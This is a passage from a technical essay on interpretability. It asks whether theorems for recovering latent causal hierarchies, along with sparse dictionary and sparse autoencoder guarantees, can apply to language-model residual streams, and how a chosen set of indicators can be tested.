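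In this model, the arrows run from the tokens up to the latent variables, the reverse of the usual direction. Each latent variable is an exact function of its parents, like a label that summarises a step. The theorem therefore needs pure parents instead of pure children. Every latent variable must have at least one parent that affects no other latent variable, and that parent must have more possible values than the latent variable has states. This parent serves as the local cue because, once the analyst conditions on the latent variable's other parents, the table linking it to the other tokens has a visibly reduced rank.

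For example, after 2(x + 3) = 14, a solver might write x + 3 = 7 or 2x + 6 = 14. This small difference shows whether the solver chose to divide or to expand. The theorem also requires that different choices have different observable consequences and that no two latent variables have exactly the same neighbours.

Once the lowest level is known, its variables become the observed variables for the next level, as in Kong and colleagues' 2023 procedure. The latent variables are functions of the tokens, so the text contains all the information needed to determine them. The theorem therefore finds summaries of the text, which are more like the quantities a network computes than like a writer's unrecorded intentions.

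The test would be hard to apply to ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table for a single pair of tokens has 2.5 billion cells, and the proof compares one token with all the others together. It also requires each token position to have the same role in every trace.

The experiments measure how well models solve string-manipulation tasks built from 24 functions and 10 ways of passing results between them, and they include no rank tests. After supervised training on three-step problems, one model solved 4.8% of unseen four-step problems. Reinforcement learning on single functions raised this to 14.8%, and reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%. Practice at combining functions clearly helped, as the theory predicts, but the gain doesn't show that the model recovered the latent variables in the theorem.

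Kong, Liu and colleagues also compared solutions to 643 mathematics problems from two versions of Qwen3-4B. The version trained with reinforcement learning used more varied sequences of two or three skills. Here too, they measured the text, not the network's activations.

### Causes of the text and variables the network uses

Anyone who wants to understand a network can object to treating the text as the observed data. A hierarchy recovered from tokens describes the causes of the text, and an analyst could recover it without a network. The network may use different variables, even if it predicts the text perfectly.

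In the cookery example, one network might use an early layer to add the evidence from the two words and store the total. Another might keep the two pieces of evidence in separate coordinates until the output step, which adds them. A third might store which of the four word pairs occurred and look up the answer. All three give the same predictions, so tests on the text can't distinguish them, but only the first has a coordinate for the topic before the output step.

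Liu, Gong and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation. Its proof uses only the model's next-token probabilities and the form of its output step, so it would apply equally to a lookup table with the same outputs. The theorem also covers only the final layer, whereas Shai and colleagues had to combine several layers to find one set of beliefs.

To predict text accurately, a network needs some equivalent of the evidence about any hidden cause that affects the coming words. The causes of the text therefore provide a list of quantities to look for in the network. Shai and colleagues' experiments support this, since they used a simple linear map to recover beliefs about the hidden causes from the activations, including distinctions that weren't needed to predict the next token alone.

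An experimenter can test whether the network uses a quantity, rather than merely contains it, by changing the quantity and observing the output. In the cookery example, a text with one "pan" has log odds of 1.39, and the next word is "pan" with probability 0.68. If a coordinate holds the log odds and the network uses it according to Bayes' rule, then adding 1.39 to it should raise the probability of "pan" to 0.76, just as a second "pan" in the text would. A network that kept separate records of the two words would respond differently to this change.

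Existing interventions are less specific. Liu, Gao and colleagues replaced 10,000 final-layer vectors in Pythia-70m with reconstructions from ConCA or an SAE, and the ConCA reconstructions changed the model's predictions less. They replaced each vector as a whole, so we can't tell from the result whether any single unit acts as the probability of a concept. The final layer is also one matrix away from the output. To learn which variables the network uses before that layer, an experimenter would have to change one estimated concept at a time in an earlier layer.

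## Do theorems without pure children solve the problem?

Each way of choosing observed variables considered so far has some difficulty providing pure children. Several newer theorems don't require pure children, at least at the lowest level of a hierarchy. If one of these applied to the residual stream, an analyst could use the vector as it is, without first finding clean indicators. The theorems replace purity with weaker conditions, but heavily overlapping features violate most of those too.

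### Regions of the vector space

*Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to what such an analyst needs. In its model, an observed vector is x = g(d, c), where d lists discrete concepts, such as whether a picture shows a dog, and c contains continuous quantities, such as size and lighting. Higher-level discrete variables can affect x only through d.

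A joint state is one setting of all the concepts in d, for instance "dog, indoors, no collar". As c varies with the joint state fixed, x moves within a region of the vector space. Kong, Chen and colleagues assume that g is invertible, so the regions of different joint states can't overlap. They also assume that c varies over a connected range and g is continuous in c, so each region is in one piece. The separate pieces of the distribution then correspond to the joint states, and an analyst who knew the whole distribution could tell which state produced any given x. This step works in any axes and doesn't require dividing the vector into indicators.

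For example, suppose "dog" is the only concept and x is a single number. For texts without a dog, x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and for texts with one, it lies between 0.8 and 2.2. We can infer two states from the gap between these ranges. If x can be as low as 0.1 for texts that mention a dog only in passing, the ranges overlap, g is no longer invertible, and the two regions merge.

Slight overlap may be harmless in practice. In simulations, Kong, Chen and colleagues generated x from Gaussian clusters, which always overlap a little, and still recovered nine small graphs with average F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.98.

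A language model has a finite vocabulary, so it can receive only finitely many texts of a given length. Each text gives one vector, so the possible vectors in the residual stream are isolated points, not regions. If each point counted as its own joint state, the analyst would merely recover the text. To get concepts, the analyst has to group nearby points into regions, and the theorem doesn't determine how near they must be.

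### When one concept's children include another's

A joint state is only a label for a combination of concepts. To split it into separate concepts, the analyst needs to divide x into observed variables x₁, x₂, …, which may be single numbers or blocks of numbers. The theorem then requires that no concept's observed children be a subset of another's.

This no-subset condition is weaker than purity. Suppose one concept affects x₁ and x₂, a second affects x₂ and x₃, and a third affects x₁ and x₃. Every observed variable has two parents, so none is a pure child, but no concept's children include all of another's.

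A case that violates the condition shows why the theorem needs it. Let A and B be yes-or-no concepts, where x₁ depends only on A and x₂ depends on both. B then has no pure child, because its only child, x₂, is also a child of A. Now define B′ to equal B when A is off and the opposite of B when A is on. A and B′ together determine B, so x₂ is also a function of A and B′. Both descriptions have the same arrows and fit the same data, so the analyst faces the "grue" problem again, one level further up, and has no reason to prefer B to B′.

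Adding a variable x₃ that depends only on B removes the ambiguity. In terms of A and B′, x₃ would have two parents with four joint states, but only two different distributions across those states. The theorem's conditions rule this out because they require each joint state of a variable's parents to give it a different distribution.

Superposition violates the no-subset condition. In the model x = Wf, a feature's children are the coordinates where its direction has a nonzero entry. Nothing in training favors exact zeros, so every feature affects every coordinate. All features then have the same children, which makes each feature's set of children a subset of every other's. The analyst might still recover the joint states but couldn't split them into concepts.

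Choosing better axes could help in principle. In a stream of 512 numbers with 32,768 features in general position, no coordinate can be a pure child, but each can be unaffected by up to 511 features. Across 512 axes, the average feature could therefore leave about eight coordinates unaffected. If each feature left a different set of eight unaffected, no feature's children would include all of another's.

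But the analyst would already have to know the features' directions to find such axes. Each coordinate would also still have more than 32,000 parents. If the features are yes-or-no, each coordinate would have more than 2³²⁰⁰⁰ regions, too many to count.

Kong, Chen and colleagues defend the condition for images by pointing out that low-level concepts, such as a dog's ear and eye, affect different parts of the picture. Separately run passages are the nearest equivalent in text, but the children of a topic that affects every passage include all the children of a concept confined to one passage. To avoid this, the analyst could merge each passage's own concepts into one variable with many states and place the topic above these variables. Each passage would then be a pure child again, so the weaker condition would offer no advantage.

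### Concepts that imply or exclude each other

Splitting the joint state also requires every combination of concept values, including those of higher-level variables, to have positive probability. A hierarchy of concepts often violates this. If "animal" is on in every text where "dog" is on, the combination "dog but no animal" has probability zero.

The analyst could still recover the three regions (no animal, an animal other than a dog, and a dog), because that step doesn't use the positive-probability condition. But two separate yes-or-no concepts would need four regions, and three isn't a product of two whole numbers greater than one. The theorem's conditions therefore allow only a single concept with three states, which merges the two levels. Mutually exclusive siblings have the same problem, since "cat and dog" has probability zero if no token activates both.

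The number of joint states is also a practical obstacle. A hundred yes-or-no concepts have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, joint states. A trillion tokens could cover at most one in 10¹⁸ of these.

Sparsity can reduce the number of joint states, but only by violating the condition that every state has positive probability. If no more than five of the hundred concepts are ever on together, only about 79 million joint states occur, and a large corpus might cover many of them, but all the other states have probability zero. If each concept is instead on independently for 5% of tokens, every state is possible and the condition holds, but the state with all hundred on has a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰.

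### Pure children return at the next level

Once the concepts are separate, they become the observed variables for the levels above. Kong, Chen and colleagues count latent states by the nonnegative rank of joint probability tables, as in the "pan" and "ball" example. Because this rank is slow to compute, they use ordinary matrix rank in practice.

At this stage, the theorem requires pure children again. The pure children of a latent variable with k states must have at least k + 1 joint states, and so must a separate set of its neighbours. A yes-or-no latent variable therefore needs either one pure child with three states or two yes-or-no pure children. The theorem also rules out triangles of directly linked variables.

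This is less than the three pure children per latent variable that some earlier discrete theorems required. But "cat" and "dog" are still unsuitable as separate indicators of "animal", because they exclude each other. The theorem drops the purity requirement between concepts and measurements but keeps a version of it between concepts.

The analyst recovers only a class of graphs that imply the same independences, so some arrows may have no definite direction. Where the rank test can't distinguish a latent variable from its parent, the method merges the two.

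### High-level concepts as effects of low-level ones

Mutually exclusive siblings violate the usual assumption that siblings are independent given their parent. *Beyond the Black Box* (Kong, Xie et al., 2025) avoids this assumption by reversing the arrows, so that low-level concepts determine high-level ones. In this selection model, the data contain only the combinations of low-level concepts that pass the selection. For example, wheels, a frame and handlebars form a bicycle only in certain arrangements, so these parts depend on one another in pictures of bicycles.

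This model easily accommodates exclusion. Suppose "cat" and "dog" are each on half the time, independently, and "one animal" means that exactly one of them is on. When "one animal" is true, "cat" and "dog" never occur together, even though neither affects the other. A model with arrows from the general to the specific would need an additional arrow between "cat" and "dog".

Since the arrows now run upwards, a low-level concept is a parent and a high-level one is its child. The theorem requires each parent to be the only common parent of some set of its children. Suppose the high-level concepts are "bicycle" (wheels and handlebars), "car" (wheels and doors) and "house" (doors and a roof). Wheels are the only common parent of "bicycle" and "car", and doors are the only common parent of "car" and "house". Handlebars fail the condition, because their only child is "bicycle", which also has wheels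 as a parent. They would meet it if there were another concept with handlebars but no wheels, such as "jet ski".

This is the no-subset condition in another form, since a parent fails it exactly when another parent shares all of its children. But the condition now concerns links between concepts, so it doesn't matter whether every concept affects every coordinate. In this respect, the selection theorem suits a residual stream better than the discrete theorem does.

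The proof requires information from outside the image, which paired text provides. A change in the caption changes the distribution of the most abstract visual concepts, and the analyst can use these changes to identify which group of concepts each caption variable depends on. The analyst can also isolate the concepts that two groups share and, with enough overlaps, separate individual concepts. The recovered concepts are then used in place of the caption to identify the level below.

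For this to work, a caption variable with n parents needs at least n + 1 values that affect the parents' distribution in sufficiently different ways. A yes-or-no tag can therefore have only one parent.

An analyst of a residual stream would need an equivalent of a caption. The input text won't work because it determines the activations exactly, while the theorem requires a smooth distribution of concept values for each caption. Library subject headings might work, since many texts share one heading.

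Invertibility is harder to satisfy. At every level, a smooth function with a smooth inverse must map the concepts and independent noise one-to-one to x. This fails if the vector holds more independent continuous features than it has coordinates. Sparse features are also a problem because they don't have smooth densities.

Kong, Xie and colleagues consider invertibility natural for images, which have many pixels. They acknowledge that nobody can directly validate assumptions about an unobserved process, and they offer experiments on image generators as supporting evidence.

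### When sparse data determine the features

Sparse dictionary theory covers the case of more features than coordinates. It doesn't recover a hierarchy, but it could supply the lowest level of one. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, study data of the form y = Aa, where each column of A is a feature's direction and a is a vector of m feature strengths, at most k of which are nonzero.

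The theorem assumes the spark condition, which says that no two different lists of coefficients with at most k nonzero entries give the same data vector y. If the samples are also varied enough, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with equally sparse lists must contain the same features, up to order and scale, whichever algorithm found it.

For example, if each sample has two active features, samples with features 1 and 2 active fill one plane, and samples with features 1 and 3 active fill another. The planes meet in a line, which is the direction of feature 1.

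This argument needs many different active sets (sets of features that are on together). One version of the theorem uses k + 1 random samples from every possible set of k features. With 100 features, two active at a time, there are 4,950 sets, so 14,850 samples are enough. With 65,536 features, 40 active at a time, there are more than 10¹⁴⁴ sets.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that far fewer active sets can be enough, and they extend the result to noisy data. They also show that almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies the spark condition. Eighty coordinates would therefore be enough for 40 active features, so the condition is probably mild for a residual stream. However, checking it for a particular large matrix is computationally intractable.

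The active sets must instead have the singleton intersection property, which means that for each feature, all the active sets that contain it have only that feature in common. For example, if we arrange 100 features in a ten-by-ten grid and let each row and each column be an active set, any feature's row and column share only that feature. This collection has 20 active sets, out of about 17 trillion possible sets of ten features.

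The theorem still requires more than 150 trillion samples from each of the 20 sets. That number comes from a worst-case counting argument, and practical algorithms may need far fewer.

The analyst doesn't have to know the exact number of features. In the grid example, a dictionary with 110 columns that fits the data well enough must still contain at least 90 of the 100 true directions, up to a small error.

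### Why a hierarchy makes the dictionary ambiguous

The singleton intersection property is the no-subset condition again, applied to the active sets that contain a given feature. If every active set that contains "dog" also contains "animal", the property fails.

The features are then ambiguous, whatever method of proof one uses. Suppose a text about a dog has the activation vector

x = a·v_animal + b·v_dog

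where a and b are the strengths of the two features. The same vector can also be written as

x = (a − b)·v_animal + b·(v_dog + v_animal)

The second description uses a different direction for "dog", but it reconstructs x exactly and has no more active features than the first. Adding any other multiple of v_animal to v_dog would work as well. Requiring non-negative strengths doesn't single out one direction for "dog" either, because subtracting v_animal from v_dog gives the strengths a + b and b, both positive.

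If a equals b, the second description uses one active feature instead of two, so a search for the sparsest description would select it. This is the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in trained SAEs.

Exceptions can restore uniqueness by creating active sets that contain a child feature without its parent, as would happen if the model activated "dog" without "animal" for the phrase "hot dog". But Chanin and colleagues' simulations showed absorption despite such exceptions. Training minimises a penalised error, so it may produce absorbed features even when the data permit only one exact sparse solution.

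The strengths must also vary freely within each active set. If "animal" were always exactly as strong as "dog" in texts about dogs, we could recover only the sum of the two directions from those texts.

Noise is a further difficulty. Garfinkle and Hillar's bound on the error in the recovered features is proportional to the reconstruction error, but it applies only when the reconstruction error is small enough. Bussmann and colleagues' standard SAE left 28% of the variance unexplained, so its typical reconstruction error was about half as long as the vector's typical deviation from its mean, which does not seem small.

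### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Training can fail to find the answer even when it is unique, so Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) propose a new training algorithm for SAEs in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Their statistical model treats each activation vector as a non-negative combination of a few features from a larger dictionary. Because the data may permit several such descriptions, they add conditions that make the features identifiable.

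Their algorithm adjusts each SAE latent's bias, the number added before the nonlinearity, to control how often that latent is active. They prove that a version of the algorithm recovers all the features when the data come from their statistical model, and they believe it is the first SAE training method with such a guarantee. In tests on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, a practical variant learned more consistent features across runs than TopK SAEs.

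This helps with the instability that Paulo and Belrose reported, but consistency doesn't make SAE latents suitable indicators. Two runs could agree on an "animal" latent that stays off for cats in both. The proof applies to a language model's activations only if they follow the statistical model it assumes, and neither good reconstruction nor agreement between runs can establish that.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves another condition for full recovery: the true features are an optimal solution for the SAE when features are so sparse that almost every activation vector has only one active feature. With several active features, the SAE may shrink some of them or lose them. A hierarchy conflicts with this condition because a token that activates both "dog" and "animal" has two active features.

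The proof also assumes non-positive interference, meaning that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane satisfy this. But a space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d such directions, so a stream of 512 numbers could hold no more than 1,024 features. That would be mild superposition, since researchers usually look for tens of thousands of features.

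### Linear models with impure indicators

Other theorems drop purity but keep linear relations, and gain extra information by assuming non-Gaussian noise. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Independent Component Analysis for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables*, allow observed variables to affect each other. A simple case has one latent variable L and three observed variables:

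x₁ = L + ε₁

x₂ = L + ½x₁ + ε₂

x₃ = L + ½x₂ + ε₃

Here x₂ and x₃ are not pure children, because each has another observed variable as a parent. But x₁, x₂ − ½x₁ and x₃ − ½x₂ each equal L plus one noise term, so they are independent given L. The method searches for combinations with this property, using rank tests or a related test of independence.

The search has more than one solution, because the noise ε₁ can swap roles with L. Xia and colleagues prove that no other solution has fewer nonzero coefficients than the true one, and they use this to choose between solutions. In their check of all 32,768 graphs with one latent variable and six observed variables in a fixed causal order, the true solution had 13.5 nonzero coefficients on average, compared with 15.7 for the next sparsest.

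Their theorem requires each latent variable to have at least three neighbours and two children, but the children don't have to be pure. To find higher levels, the procedure replaces each recovered latent variable with a suitable combination of its descendants and repeats the search.

This could solve the earlier example, in which one attention layer averaged over previous tokens and made the rank test wrongly indicate a two-level hierarchy. In that example, each position's value is a weighted sum of earlier positions' values, the topic and the position's own word, as this model allows. If the words' noise is non-Gaussian and the analyst includes every position from the first onwards, the theorem should identify a single topic and arrows from earlier positions to later ones.

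Real attention is harder to handle because its weights change with the content and a document's positions share many causes. Xia and colleagues mainly discuss the case where observed variables share at most one latent variable, though they say most results extend to several. On simulated graphs with three to six observed variables, their method's average F1 scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. The scores varied widely between runs, but all four competing methods scored zero on one graph with many links between observed variables.

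Each observed variable still needs its own noise, which rules out successive layers and coordinates that share all their noise.

### What remains when the graph is unrestricted

Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, allow observed and latent variables to affect each other in any pattern, including loops, as long as the relations are linear and the noise is non-Gaussian. The analyst recovers a class of graphs that they cannot tell apart using observational data. This class may contain one graph or several.

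These theorems exclude only latent variables that nobody could detect. For example, the effect of a latent variable with a single child looks the same as that child's own noise.

From their result, we can work out what an analyst can learn when every latent variable affects every coordinate. Suppose L₁ and L₂ directly affect three coordinates with strengths (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2), and L₁ also affects L₂, so that L₂ = L₁ + N, where N is L₂'s own noise. The coordinates then contain L₁ with total strengths (4, 3, 5) and N with strengths (3, 1, 2). Two unconnected latent variables with these strengths would produce the same data, so the analyst cannot detect the arrow from L₁ to L₂.

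Dai and colleagues decide whether two graphs are equivalent by comparing their path ranks. A path rank is the largest number of directed paths, with no variable in common, from one set of variables to a set of observed variables. If every latent variable already has an arrow to every coordinate, and coordinates affect nothing, adding arrows between latent variables leaves all the path ranks unchanged. So in a linear model with dense superposition and any number of latent variables, every possible hierarchy among them fits the data equally well.

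With cleaner indicators, the arrow from L₁ to L₂ would be detectable. Suppose L₁ directly affects only coordinates 1 and 2, and L₂ directly affects only 3 and 4. If L₁ also affects L₂, then L₁ and N affect coordinates 3 and 4 in the same proportions. Separate direct effects of L₁ on those coordinates would have the same proportions only by coincidence. Such evidence doesn't strictly require pure children, but some arrows from latent to observed variables have to be missing.

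Dai and colleagues note that extra information, such as interventions or a preference for sparse graphs, can distinguish between equivalent graphs. A sparse graph has few arrows, which is different from having few features active on each token.

The theorems make the following demands:

| Theorem | Condition on links or active sets | Other main demands | Does a residual stream meet them? |
|---|---|---|---|
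| Kong, Chen and colleagues | no concept's observed children are a subset of another's | separate regions, all joint states possible, pure children at higher levels | no, if features overlap in every coordinate or imply one another |
| Kong, Xie and colleagues | each concept is the only common parent of some of its children | invertibility, smooth densities, captions or similar labels | no, if it holds more independent continuous features than coordinates |
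| Hillar and Sommer | samples from every possible active set | exact sparsity, spark condition | spark condition plausible, but not the variety of active sets |
| Garfinkle and Hillar | active sets that contain a feature share only that feature | small reconstruction error, many samples per set | no, if one feature always implies another |
| Chen and colleagues | conditions that make the features identifiable | activations follow a sparse, non-negative statistical model | unknown |
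| *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* | almost always one active feature | no positive dot products between features | no, if a token activates both a concept and its parent |
| Xia and colleagues | three neighbours and two children per latent variable, pure or not | linear relations, non-Gaussian noise, own noise | not for coordinates or layers, unknown for separate passages |
| Dai and colleagues | none | linear relations, non-Gaussian noise, own noise | not for coordinates, and dense overlap would hide the hierarchy anyway |

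## How can a choice of indicators be tested?

No theorem applies directly to a residual stream, so an analyst has to choose indicators and then check the choice. Structure-learning methods return a graph for almost any list of variables, so obtaining one does not show that the indicators were well chosen. Two studies have built graphs over SAE latents and supported them mainly with interventions, in which an experimenter changes one latent and measures what else changes.

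### A concept graph inside an image generator

Kong, Xie and colleagues proved their selection theorem and also ran an experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model that turns random noise into a picture over a series of timesteps. They trained a separate SAE with 5,120 latents at each of timesteps 899, 500 and 100. Timesteps count down, so 899 is near the start, when the picture is mostly noise, and 100 is near the end. For 10,000 captions, they recorded whether each latent was among the most active, then ran the PC algorithm on these yes-or-no values to link latents across timesteps.

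In the graph for a cat, one latent at timestep 899 covers the whole face, one at 500 covers the middle of the face, and one at 100 covers the eyes. To see whether this pattern is general, the paper measures how much of the picture the most active latent affects. It also measures how much the finished picture changes when that latent is removed, using LPIPS, a score that is 0 for identical pictures and rises as they look less alike.

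| Timestep | Share of picture affected | Change after removal (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 53% | 0.220 |
| 500 | 30% | 0.020 |
| 100 | 27% | 0.002 |

These figures fit a hierarchy that runs from wholes to parts, but timing could also explain them. A change near the start has more steps in which to spread, so removing a random direction would probably alter the picture more at timestep 899 than at timestep 100, but the experiment did not make this comparison.

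The latents were useful for controlling the model. When Kong, Xie and colleagues suppressed a latent for nudity, the detection rate on one set of adversarial prompts fell from 98.7% to 0.66%, the lowest of the methods they compared. Scores on ordinary prompts barely changed. In their own figures, a method called MACE had a lower average on another prompt set (0.70% against 1.05%) and several methods did better on a third, although they claim the best results on every benchmark.

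In a task that involved adding mountains to landscapes, the edited pictures had a similarity of 0.91 to the originals, compared with 0.83 for SAE steering that ignored the hierarchy. Part of that gain may come from intervening at a suitable timestep, which doesn't require knowing any links between latents.

The PC algorithm also assumes that no hidden variable causes two of the measured ones. Suppose three SAE latents are ideal indicators of one hidden cause. Each pair correlates, and conditioning on the third latent doesn't remove the correlation, so the algorithm links all three directly. Six such indicators would give 15 links. The structure that a latent hierarchy theorem is used to find would therefore appear as a dense cluster with no hidden variable.

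The graph also depends on how many latents the SAE keeps active. With 100 active at timestep 500, the graph became dense and hard to read, and with four it was too sparse to account for the picture. Kong, Xie and colleagues used ten, which gave the least overlap between latents and the best coverage of the picture. Those criteria are reasonable for choosing a display, but they don't show that the graph with ten is correct.

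### A concept graph for a language model

In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) built a directed graph over SAE latents in GPT-2 Medium. They averaged the layer-12 residual stream over the tokens of each question and trained an SAE with 256 latents, of which 13 are active per question. They took the 64 most often active latents and fitted a linear model in which each latent is a weighted sum of the others, with penalties on cycles and weight size. Three sets of 300 reasoning questions gave three graphs with 226 to 260 links each.

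The Causal Fidelity Score compares chosen latents with random ones. A latent's effect is the average change in the latents it is linked to when its activation is set to zero. The score is the effect of a chosen latent divided by the effect of a random one, capped at 10 and then averaged over 20 pairs.

| How the latents were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing links in the graph | 5.65 |
| Highest variance ("ROME-style tracing") | 3.38 |
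| Largest activations ("SAE-only") | 2.48 |
| At random | 1.03 |

ROME's original tracing method involves corrupting a model's input and observing what happens inside the model. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline here only ranks latents by variance.

The bigger problem is that the interventions take place in the fitted equations, not in GPT-2. If latent i has activation cᵢ and the link from i to j has weight Wᵢⱼ, setting cᵢ to zero changes the prediction for j by cᵢWᵢⱼ. The score therefore measures weights in the graph and favours latents with many links in that graph.

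Random latents often have no outgoing links, so their effect is zero and the ratio reaches its cap of 10. If 52% of random latents had no links and every other ratio were 1, the score would be 0.52 × 10 + 0.48 × 1, or about 5.7, even if the links had nothing to do with GPT-2. Comparing random latents with each other would then give about 2.7, because a quarter of the pairs would have a linked latent in the numerator and an unlinked one in the denominator. The reported random score of 1.03 is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that many ratios hit the cap.

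Song and colleagues' relation scores for delayed links had a related weakness, since a sparse matrix inflates them too.

Meherab and colleagues train the SAE with a penalty on covariance between latents, to encourage separate concepts. If the penalty removed all of this covariance, neither a linear graph nor a rank test could show any structure among the latents.

### What an intervention can establish

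Suppose an SAE latent's direction is the sum of a "cat" direction and an "indoors" direction. Adding it to the activations makes the model write about indoor cats, and an experimenter who checks for cats will count this as a success. But the latent has two parents, so it isn't a pure child. A steering effect therefore doesn't establish that an indicator is pure, because impure indicators also have effects.

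Conversely, a latent can pass a strict causal test and still be a poor indicator. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched 3.9 million SAE latents from six language models for ones that respond to a single word and its variants. They removed each such latent's contribution to the residual stream and ran the rest of the model. In 178 of 208 layers, this lowered the model's score for that word significantly more than removing matched random latents did.

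This experiment is much stronger evidence than a score computed from a fitted graph, because it changes the network itself. But single-word latents almost never fire together (Cho and colleagues report an overlap of less than 0.001), so a rank test would group them whatever the words mean.

The experiment is more directly relevant to the requirement that observed variables be leaves. For 92 to 100% of the starting layers in two families of SAEs, GemmaScope and BatchTopK, removing a single-word latent changed how at least one later layer represented the word. For a third family, LlamaScope, the figure was 31 to 34%. So an indicator in one layer can affect an indicator in another. An analyst can test this point of the checklist by switching off one proposed indicator and recording the others. If an indicator in a later layer changes, the one switched off is not a leaf.

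Removing a LlamaScope latent also had less effect on how its own layer represented the word. The word's rank among the layer's predictions at most doubled for 96 to 98% of latents, compared with 62 to 71% in most of the other settings. Other latents seem to compensate, which could mean that the word has several indicators or that several latents are near-copies with the same noise.

Cho and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to SAE training. They say they compared SAEs on the same base model, but their LlamaScope results come only from Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1, and the others come mostly from Gemma models. Their comparison of GemmaScope with BatchTopK is cleaner, because it matches 627 words within the same models. In that comparison, BatchTopK latents had the larger effect on later layers. When the researchers changed only the activation function, on one layer of one model, latents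 trained with a competitive rule like BatchTopK's had the smaller effect on the word's rank. So even for the simplest latents, causal effects depend on how the SAE was made.

### Planting a known hierarchy

An experimenter who generates artificial activations from a known hierarchy can check a recovered graph against that hierarchy. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides most of what this test requires. Its standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. 10,880 of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only when its parent does and siblings never fire together.

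One experiment compared several kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, by matching each latent to its closest planted feature. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, detected its features with an average F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained on the activations with labels for whether each feature was on, reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information about when these features were on, and the SAE latents lost some of it. This gap suggests that a set of indicators can fail the checklist's information conservation criterion even when the original vector meets it, at least for information about whether features are on. A fuller test would train the probes on all the SAE latents together.

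An F1 score doesn't measure whether the remaining errors matter for a rank test. They matter if different latents share them. With planted features, an experimenter could check whether two latents' errors correlate given the true features.

The benchmark scores features but not the links between them. Its standard trees also violate the theorems' conditions, because sibling features exclude each other. An experimenter could adapt the benchmark by allowing siblings to fire together, switching off the extra correlations between features, and adding only the lowest features to the activations. The indicators would then be the 8,192 lowest features, in groups of four, and a hierarchy method should find 2,048 latent variables above them, 512 above those, and 128 at the top.

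The experimenter should run the method first on the true strengths of the lowest features, then on the candidate indicators. If only the first run recovers the trees, the indicators are the problem, most likely because too few are pure children. An SAE with 4,096 latents would be at a disadvantage because it has room for only half of the lowest features.

Many SAEs fail even at an easier task. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents. By the spark condition, 100 dimensions are enough in principle for up to 50 active features. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

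When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features, whereas a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

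Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right variables. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that as they packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active latents one at a time, explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

Synthetic data with planted features can rule out a method more easily than they can justify one. TopK's advantage on Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data did not carry over to a real language model. The planted features are also linear directions by design, while a language model may represent some concepts differently. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses the same data to check whether the usual SAE scores track an SAE's true quality. A score that does would be a better guide on real activations, where the true features are unknown.

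### Rank tests on held-out documents

On real activations, an analyst can still test whether the proposed groups of indicators behave as the theorems predict. Sixty-four indicators contain 635,376 sets of four, so if the analyst searches all of them for determinants near zero, some will be near zero by chance. For a fair test, the analyst forms the groups on one half of the data and recomputes the determinants on the other half. The data should be split by document rather than by token, because neighbouring tokens are nearly the same sample.

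Sample size matters more than usual because a rank test passes a group when it fails to find a violation. In the six-indicator example, mixing a tenth of z₂ into x₁ changed a determinant from zero to −0.075, and 10,000 samples were enough to detect this. With 300 samples, the number of questions used for each of Meherab and colleagues' graphs, the determinant's standard error is about 0.12, so the impure indicator would usually pass.

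This test covers two points of the checklist, pure children and own noise. One sign of failure is a determinant that was near zero in the first half and is clearly nonzero in the second. Another is a count of latent variables that keeps growing as the analyst adds documents, because the analyst can detect more contamination from slightly impure indicators with more data. The count should level off if the indicators are good.

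The analyst should also check the signs of the covariances and make sure no indicator needs a negative noise variance. These checks detect mutually exclusive latents and, sometimes, indicators that summarise others.

Rank tests can reject a choice of indicators, but they can't establish that no other choice would do as well. In the "grue" example, the sums and differences passed every test that the original indicators passed.

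### Discarding impure indicators and counting the rest

When some groups fail, the analyst can still keep part of the list. Silva and colleagues' procedure includes a step called purification, which keeps only the indicators that fit a pure model.

The pattern of failures can identify the contaminated indicator, as it does for x₁. Suppose we test x₁, x₂ and x₃, which measure z₁, together with x₅, which measures z₂. If all four were pure, all three ways of splitting them into pairs would give zero. But only the split {x₁, x₅} against {x₂, x₃} gives zero, and the other two give 0.075 in absolute value. Replacing x₅ with x₄ or x₆ produces the same pattern. In each case, the split that gives zero pairs x₁ with the indicator of z₂, so x₁ is the one to discard.

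After that, z₁ has only two indicators left, so the analyst can no longer check them this way. Discarding x₂ by mistake would also have removed all the failures, because two indicators are too few to reveal slight contamination in one of them. An analyst should therefore have at least three candidates per latent variable, even when the theorem requires only two.

The useful result is the number of latent variables that still have enough indicators. Suppose each latent variable starts with four candidates, and each candidate is pure with the same probability, independently of the others:

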